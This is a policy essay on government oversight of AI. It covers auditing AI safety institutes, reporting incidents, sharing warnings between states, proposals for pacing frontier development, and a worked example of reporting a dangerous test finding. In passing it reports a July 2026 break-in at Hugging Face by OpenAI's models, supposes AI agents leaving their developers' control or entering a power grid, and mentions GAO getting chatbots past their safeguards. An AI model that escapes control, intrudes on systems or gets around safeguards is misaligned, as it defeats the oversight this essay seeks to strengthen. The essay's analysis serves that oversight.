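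The failures are easier to interpret. The Health Regulations show that a duty to report achieves little if the body that must report also decides when the time limit starts. On chemical weapons, the parties received good advice on time but could not agree on how to act on it. The overdue air reviews show that a deadline needs someone to complain when it is missed. Legislators probably neglect the quick procedure for changing the rules more often than any other feature. Governments adopted the latest amendments to the Health Regulations in June 2024, but the amendments did not take effect until 19 September 2025, more than 15 months later, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025).

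### Would the same features work for AI?

Scientists can measure ozone or soot wherever they have an instrument, and doctors see the patients in an outbreak. Only developers can examine their unreleased AI models, so the closest comparison is the Novichok case. A duty to follow the science on AI therefore needs to include a right to demand information from whoever has it, which the ozone panels could manage without.

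AI also changes too quickly for reviews every four or five years. Even the quick Montreal procedure would struggle to keep up, since it takes at least a year to turn a proposal into a binding limit. If algorithms keep becoming about six times more efficient each year, a compute threshold set that way would be about six times too high by the time it took effect.

The CFC limits suggest a partial answer, because they were lowered on dates the parties had set in advance. A law could lower its compute threshold automatically, for example by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 6) every six months, unless the regulator published reasons to stop. If the regulator did nothing, the law would cover too many models rather than too few. It would eventually cover harmless ones, so companies would have a strong reason to give the regulator the evidence it needed to stop the reductions.

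The four questions in the Health Regulations may be even more useful, because officials can apply them as soon as they learn of an event. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would probably have met a test that requires two yes answers out of four, because it was unusual and affected a platform with users in many countries. A California official, however, said it fell below the state's threshold for a report. A similar test for AI would need different questions, such as whether a model had evaded its developer's control or whether other developers' models might do the same. It would also produce some false alarms, which seems acceptable if the only consequence is a notification.

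To prevent the delays of early 2020, the time limit for reporting should start when a company or official first learns of the event, even if nobody has finished assessing it. The authority should also be able to ask about rumours and news reports, as WHO can, and the company should have to answer by a deadline. But the company may not have noticed the event, as happened at OpenAI in July.

Complaints are harder to organise for AI than for air pollution. An environmental group can look up the date of the last ozone review and see that the next one is late, and anyone could do the same with a yearly report on AI capabilities. But if the report arrived on time and missed a dangerous ability, an outsider would rarely have the evidence to say so. Someone with access to the authority's records would have to check the report's quality.

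### Who audits the AI authorities?

In the United States, the natural candidate is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It has published a good deal on AI since 2025, but mostly on agencies' own use of it. In April 2026, GAO (2026) reported on how agencies buy AI. The next month, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its uses of AI, which it is required to do. *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, summarises another audit, which covered the advice that agencies get on AI and privacy. Executive Gov reported that the Agriculture Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that the department had missed deadlines for governing its own AI systems.

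GAO came closer to auditing oversight in September 2025, when it reviewed the federal requirements on AI and the groups that oversee and advise on it. GAO reports that officials from the White House's budget and science offices declined to meet its auditors, although the science office sent written comments. If CAISSI's senior officials move to the White House as planned, partly under the head of the science office, GAO may find it harder to learn how the testing centre works.

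An audit can fail when agencies refuse to cooperate. GAO spent 18 months examining how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled data at federal agencies. Four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage at all, so the auditors could not be sure that the public's data had been safe, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026).

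The AI testing centre CAISSI also has an auditor within its own department, the Commerce Department's inspector general, who must by law conduct independent audits and inform Congress of problems. In March 2026 Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) listed 23 projects. One concerned exports of advanced computing technology to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but none concerned CAISSI. The inspector general can add projects during the year, but none of the eight latest reports on the office's *Audits and evaluations* page, from September to November, is about CAISSI, while three are about a census trial.

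This may reflect the centre's small budget, since auditors tend to focus on where the most money is spent. Auditors also need a standard to compare performance with, and no statute gives CAISI one. A March briefing by NIST (2026) listed the centre's aims, which included supporting the adoption of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Auditors could assess whether the centre had achieved these aims, but officials can change them at any time. A duty to test certain models and report by a certain date would give auditors something definite to check.

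A recent audit of another part of NIST shows what such a check could look like. NIST keeps a national database of software flaws, which means keeping up with a fast stream of technical reports. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that the inspector general found a growing backlog and no sustainable process for managing the database. An auditor could similarly ask how many major models CAISSI tested before their release, how long each evaluation took, and whether the results reached anyone who could act on them.

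The auditors can also test AI themselves. In covert tests in spring 2026, described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained harmful information. GAO usually reviews government, but these tests show that an audit office can produce evidence that doesn't come from a developer or an AI authority. Audits are slow, however. GAO published the results in November, and by then all four companies said their products had improved, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

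Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the tests. She will probably lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and could ask GAO to audit CAISI next.

European auditors have looked mainly at funding. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the Commission had increased funding for AI research but had no overview of the results. That audit appeared in May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, so it could not examine how the AI Office enforces the Act. The court's current programme lists 73 special reports and reviews for 2026 and 2027, and its introduction highlights subjects such as workers' skills and the wind industry. An audit of the AI Office would be useful well before the Commission reviews the Office's powers and resources in 2028, because the Commission will be assessing part of itself.

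In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) published an overview of the AI Security Institute's parent department in December 2025 (NAO (2025)). NAO's *Science and innovation* page also lists an audit of the department's accounts from July 2026. An audit of accounts can show whether the department recorded its spending properly, but not whether the Institute tested the right models or read the results correctly. The NAO's value-for-money studies would suit those questions better.

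### What courts and parliaments can do

A court can enforce a duty to keep up only if the duty is precise enough. CAISSI has no precise duty to publish, so no one can sue it for failing to. But if California's Department of Technology missed its January deadline, a resident could probably ask a state court to order it to deliver its assessment. The court would be much less willing to judge the assessment's quality.

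EU law allows a similar action against the Commission. A member state or the European Parliament can formally call on the Commission to act and, if it doesn't respond within two months, take it to court. Sweden did this when the Commission failed to set scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones, which were due in December 2013. The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden two years later, but the Commission didn't adopt its first set of criteria until 2017, almost four years late.

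The same procedure would work for the AI Act's yearly review of banned practices and high-risk uses, because that review has a date. It would work poorly for the compute threshold. The threshold has no review date, so a court would first have to find that a change had become necessary, and judges usually leave such technical judgements to the Commission.

Parliaments can ask about quality as well as dates, even without a statute. In February 2026 a British MP asked the government how adequate its risk modelling for frontier AI was. Narayan (2026) replied two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, beginning with the AI Security Institute's purpose and the experts it works with. In March Narayan received another written question, about how the Institute receives systematic information on incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. These are good questions, but ministers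 can choose how fully to answer them. A committee can press harder by calling witnesses, and it would do better still if it had an audit to draw on.

Many more people can check an authority if it publishes its evaluation methods and results. Outside researchers can then repeat the tests, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with Fudan University's. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas using test data that only NIST provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to check NIST's grading. An auditor with confidential access could check the grading while keeping the data private.

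Finding people to do such checks may be difficult, because the few organisations with the necessary skills often depend on developers for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. GAO or a parliamentary committee could then hire one of these evaluators to repeat a sample of an authority's tests, including some that had led the authority to conclude a model was safe.

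## How should the duties be divided between states and international organisations?

A state can force a company to open a model to testers, and it can keep the results secret and act on them within hours. No international organisation has any of these powers over AI developers. But other countries have good reason to doubt what a government says about its own companies, and most governments have no test results of their own to check it against. An international organisation can combine evidence from many countries, speak for those without AI companies, and reach findings that rival states might accept.

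As a rough rule, states should take on duties that need compulsion, secrecy or speed, and international organisations should take on those that need wide coverage or the trust of rival states. Few duties fit neatly into one group, so states and international organisations also owe each other some support.

### Who should do what

A developer's home state should have to test the developer's frontier models, because it has the most legal authority over the company. Other states may suspect it of being lenient with a national champion, so it should also have to share its methods and a summary of its results with them, and let a foreign institute repeat some of the tests.

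If ten institutes each insisted on testing every model themselves, one after another, and each took ten business days, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5, testing a single model would take 20 weeks. During that time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would nearly double at the pace Britain's institute measured. International bodies can help by agreeing on common methods. Without them, one institute can make little use of another's summary.

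Incident reports should also go to national authorities, which can demand a company's records and protect its trade secrets. The international task is to make the reports comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which doesn't cover the United States or China, finds that most reporting rules name a recipient but leave undefined which incidents must be reported, the deadline, or both. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many serious incidents happened. States should adopt the same definitions and send a copy of each report, with the company's secrets removed, to a shared body.

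States and international organisations both need a duty to warn. A state that learns of a danger should directly tell the states it threatens, since going through an intermediary would delay the warning. It should send the same notice to an international organisation, which can inform everyone else and ask about dangers that no state has reported. The rules for nuclear accidents are a precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the conventions on early notification and emergency assistance under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites.

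The duty to warn should apply before anyone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. But a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person does next. The paper proposes that authorities escalate a case before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Health law already works this way for a few diseases. For example, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox.

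An international organisation should summarise the science, and the UN Panel already has that job. But the Panel lacks material to work with. States that test unreleased models should have a duty to give it at least a summary of the results, perhaps after a delay of some months.

States should continue to set legal thresholds, because companies need to know which law binds them and voters need to know who is responsible for it. But every country doesn't need its own estimate of how fast algorithms improve. An international body could publish a shared estimate twice a year, and each state with a compute threshold could be required to either change the threshold or publicly explain why not.

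National regulators should check whether companies comply. A government can't credibly check itself in the same way, so other states' experts should at least review whether it ran its tests and sent its warnings.

| Task | Who should hold the duty | What the other level owes | Is this contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The developer's home state | Common methods; a foreign repeat of some tests | Partly: states may not trust each other's results |
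| Collecting incident reports | National authorities | One set of definitions; combined figures | Little in principle |
| Warning others | The state that learns of the danger, and an international organisation | Each passes on what the other lacks | Yes: a warning can expose the sender |
| Summarising the science | International organisation | Summaries of unpublished tests | Yes: the United States opposes the UN Panel |
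| Revising thresholds | States | A shared technical estimate | Yes: some want a common threshold |
| Checking compliance | States for companies; other states' experts for governments | Access to records | Yes, more than any other |

The dispute over warnings arises from the law on due diligence, because a state that sends a warning creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which a victim could later use against it. A treaty could reduce this worry by counting a prompt warning in the sender's favour. Bello makes a good case for defining thresholds jointly, but one state could then block a change to them that all the others needed.

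### Which international body?

The most modest proposal is for a body that only summarises research, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN Panel has this form. Rival states can join such a body because it doesn't ask for their secrets, but this also means it can't warn anyone about an AI model until someone else has chosen to describe it.

Others want an agency with inspectors, like the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The United States and China would negotiate it immediately and set up an initial version by 2028. The nuclear model is based on a bargain in which most states give up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. An AI version would presumably offer access to useful models in return for limits on building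 dangerous ones.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty. Inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice if they had credible information. States would also monitor each other with their own satellites and other intelligence tools, and would promise not to interfere with this monitoring. Employees who reported dangerous work would get legal protection, as would their families.

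The best objection is that the international proposals depend on tools that aren't ready for such use, including chips that meter their own work and cryptographic proof of what a company trained (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that states could detect a hidden site with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, such a site could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than California's threshold. Smaller sites might be detectable too, but nobody has established how small. The paper also leaves open the most important question, which is how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

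The inspectors' job gets harder the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the two countries make an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. But computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a secret advance would take less time each year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent global rate estimated by Epoch AI, a secret training run that needed ten months at the start of the pause would need about 17 days three years later. Inspectors who came twice a year could catch the ten-month run in progress, but the 17-day run could start and finish between visits.

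A club of national institutes would avoid most of these problems, because its members already know how to test models and can start without a treaty. The existing network has this form, but China isn't a member. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, 青原 (2026) accuses certain countries of forming small clubs outside the UN that ignore developing countries' needs. The essay doesn't name the network, and China has its own reasons for preferring forums where it has more support. Still, a network without China can't examine Chinese developers' unreleased models, and a country that had no say in the network's tests may not trust them.

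The last proposal is for the states that host frontier developers to coordinate directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for democratic governments to agree on standards with their companies, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify it. With so few parties, this could move much faster than the UN, but the people of some 190 other countries would bear the risks of a deal they hadn't seen.

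Governments can use more than one institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology, and that several would combine functions from different institutions. For now the most workable combination is probably the UN Panel for the science, the institutes for test methods, and direct contact between Washington and Beijing for emergencies. An inspectorate would need agreed limits to check compliance against, and the two governments haven't agreed on any.

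### What pacing would require governments to know

In 2026 the argument shifted towards controlling the speed of AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic in June became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of the main AI companies published an open letter, which *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covered the next day. The letter's only request, quoted by SmarterX, is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

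The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the ability to slow AI development but does not call for a slowdown. To decide when to use that ability, governments would need to know how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's supporting statement (in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) says the world may need to pace development if that acceleration becomes high enough. Governments would need an estimate like METR's for Anthropic, but unredacted and for every leading developer, including those in China.

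Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, is much more specific. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the legislation would contain:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, with a government power to block releases and internal training
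- evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access
- a speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A regulator would know much more under the first three, because it would hear of a model before training had finished. The other two would also require knowledge that no public body is known to have. To enforce the waiting period, officials would have to judge whether a model is significantly more capable than the last, which is difficult when even METR's hardest tasks can be too easy. To pace the whole industry, they would need current, comparable results for every company's internal models. Anthropic already waits 14 days before a new model may do research on improving later ones, which gives an outside tester at most ten working days.

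In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some suspicion is fair, because Amodei's company might be able to afford the cost of these rules more easily than a smaller rival. But he would also let the government block his own company's training runs, which is an odd request if he only wants to hold back competitors.

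The Qiushi essay warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for rules that different countries' regulators can connect. It doesn't call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. Public bodies would therefore need to trace incidents across borders more than measure the pace of research. 青原 would begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperating on flood forecasts may build some trust, but neither side would learn much about the other's frontier models.

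The two positions conflict over chips. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety and also wants strict controls on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. 青原 says such export controls are one reason trust has fallen and joint risk assessment has stalled. A government could believe both policies are right and still find that the controls make cooperation harder.

### Secrecy and rivals

Governments can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and sharing by separating information about a danger from the instructions for causing it. A water company needs to know that its equipment is vulnerable and how to protect it, but not the prompt that made a model find the flaw. An AI company's training methods can also stay secret, because other states rarely need them to defend themselves. The conflict is harder to resolve when a government wants to hide how it learned something or keep a newly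 found flaw for its own spies.

Rival states have more reason to hide their tests, because the results show what their best systems can do. Barnett adds that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, even though others would need to know what was inside. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but the state would then lose the use of those chips.

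Warnings about accidents are a more promising place to start. If American officials found a Chinese AI agent in a power grid, they would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack or an escape, and Beijing would badly want them to get that right. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that their officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats. But neither government's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident or sets a deadline. In November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

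The channel would work better if both countries agreed in advance on a few events that would trigger a notice, such as an AI agent leaving its developer's control and possibly entering the other country's networks. Either country could send this notice without revealing any test scores.

### Duplicate reports and countries without an institute

A developer could soon be filling in separate forms for California, New York and the EU while it is still trying to stop an AI agent. The simplest remedy is for the authorities to use a common form, and for the first one to receive it to forward it to the others.

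Some duplication is still worth keeping. If one authority decided for everyone whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in was serious enough to report, its mistakes would affect everyone. Each authority should therefore get the full report and keep the right to ask its own questions. Incompatible rules can also do direct harm. 青原 writes that flaws in widely used open-source models damaged companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that clashing disclosure rules and poor information sharing delayed the response.

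Most countries can't afford to test frontier models. If each of the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance built an institute as small as CAISSI, they would together spend about $1.2 billion a year. One shared institute with a budget like Britain's would cost about $80 million, or less than $700,000 per country. It could test released models in local languages and explain other institutes' findings to ministries without specialists.

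Members of a shared institute would have to agree on where to put it and who pays for it. If it relied on one donor, such as the United States or China, it might be slow to criticise that country's companies. It would also have no right to see unreleased models, so the states that test them would have to send it warnings. Computer emergency response teams could pass on these warnings cheaply, since many already belong to regional networks. The World Internet Conference counts such membership when it assesses how well countries can share information about AI risks.

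### A dangerous finding two weeks before release

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute is testing a model that an American company plans to release in 14 days. In 3 of 20 attempts, the model takes over a type of controller that runs water treatment plants in 40 countries. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts are independent, a 15% success rate gives about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.85^10).

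No British statute tells the Institute whom to inform. A reasonable duty might look like this:

| Deadline | Recipient | What it should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The developer | Everything, including full records of the tests |
| Same day | Britain's cybersecurity agency and the responsible minister | Everything |
| 24 hours | The US authority best able to delay the release | The result and the evidence, over a secure channel |
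| 3 days | The controller's manufacturer | The flaw, but not how the model found it |
| 7 days | Institutes that test other frontier models | The ability and the test method, without a working attack |
| Before release, or when a fix is ready if that is sooner | All 40 countries, directly and through an international organisation | Which equipment is at risk and how to protect it |
| 30 days | A parliamentary committee, in private | What the Institute found, whom it told and when |
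| Once most plants have the fix, and within six months | The public and the UN Panel | A summary, with the uncertainties |

The Institute should tell the developer first, because the developer can restrict the model within hours. If the Institute suspects that the developer already knew about the danger and hid it, it should tell the American authorities first. They need to know quickly in either case, because Britain has no power to stop the release.

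The deadline for notifying others should run from the first credible result. Testers should repeat the experiment, but the Institute can send its early messages before they finish and describe the finding as provisional. If an American team fails to reproduce it, the Institute should send a correction to everyone it told.

If the manufacturer can't produce a fix in 14 days, Britain should ask for a delay. If the company and the US government both refuse, the 40 countries still need the warning so that they can at least disconnect the controllers from the internet, even though a message to so many governments will probably leak. China should get the same warning if it uses the equipment, because its water supply is just as exposed and the notice contains no method of attack.

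A British intelligence agency might also press the Institute to delay telling the manufacturer about the flaw so that its spies could use it. The law should require a minister to approve any such delay in writing and give the reasons to the parliamentary committee.

A subtler way to avoid reporting a finding is never to record it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies this weakness in a proposal on military AI, under which a government would have to notify others only after deciding that a certain condition was met. The paper proposes that the duty begin instead with the decision to deploy a system. The equivalent for an institute would be to register every pre-release test when it begins, so that the committee could ask about any test with no recorded result.

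Information about some dangers should go to far fewer people. If the model had instead shown how to make a virus more contagious, no manufacturer could issue a fix, and every additional recipient would increase the risk of a leak. The details should stay with the developer and a few officials with security clearance in Britain and the United States. Other institutes would learn only which kind of ability to test for. Nearly all the protection would have to come from delaying the model's release until its safeguards worked.
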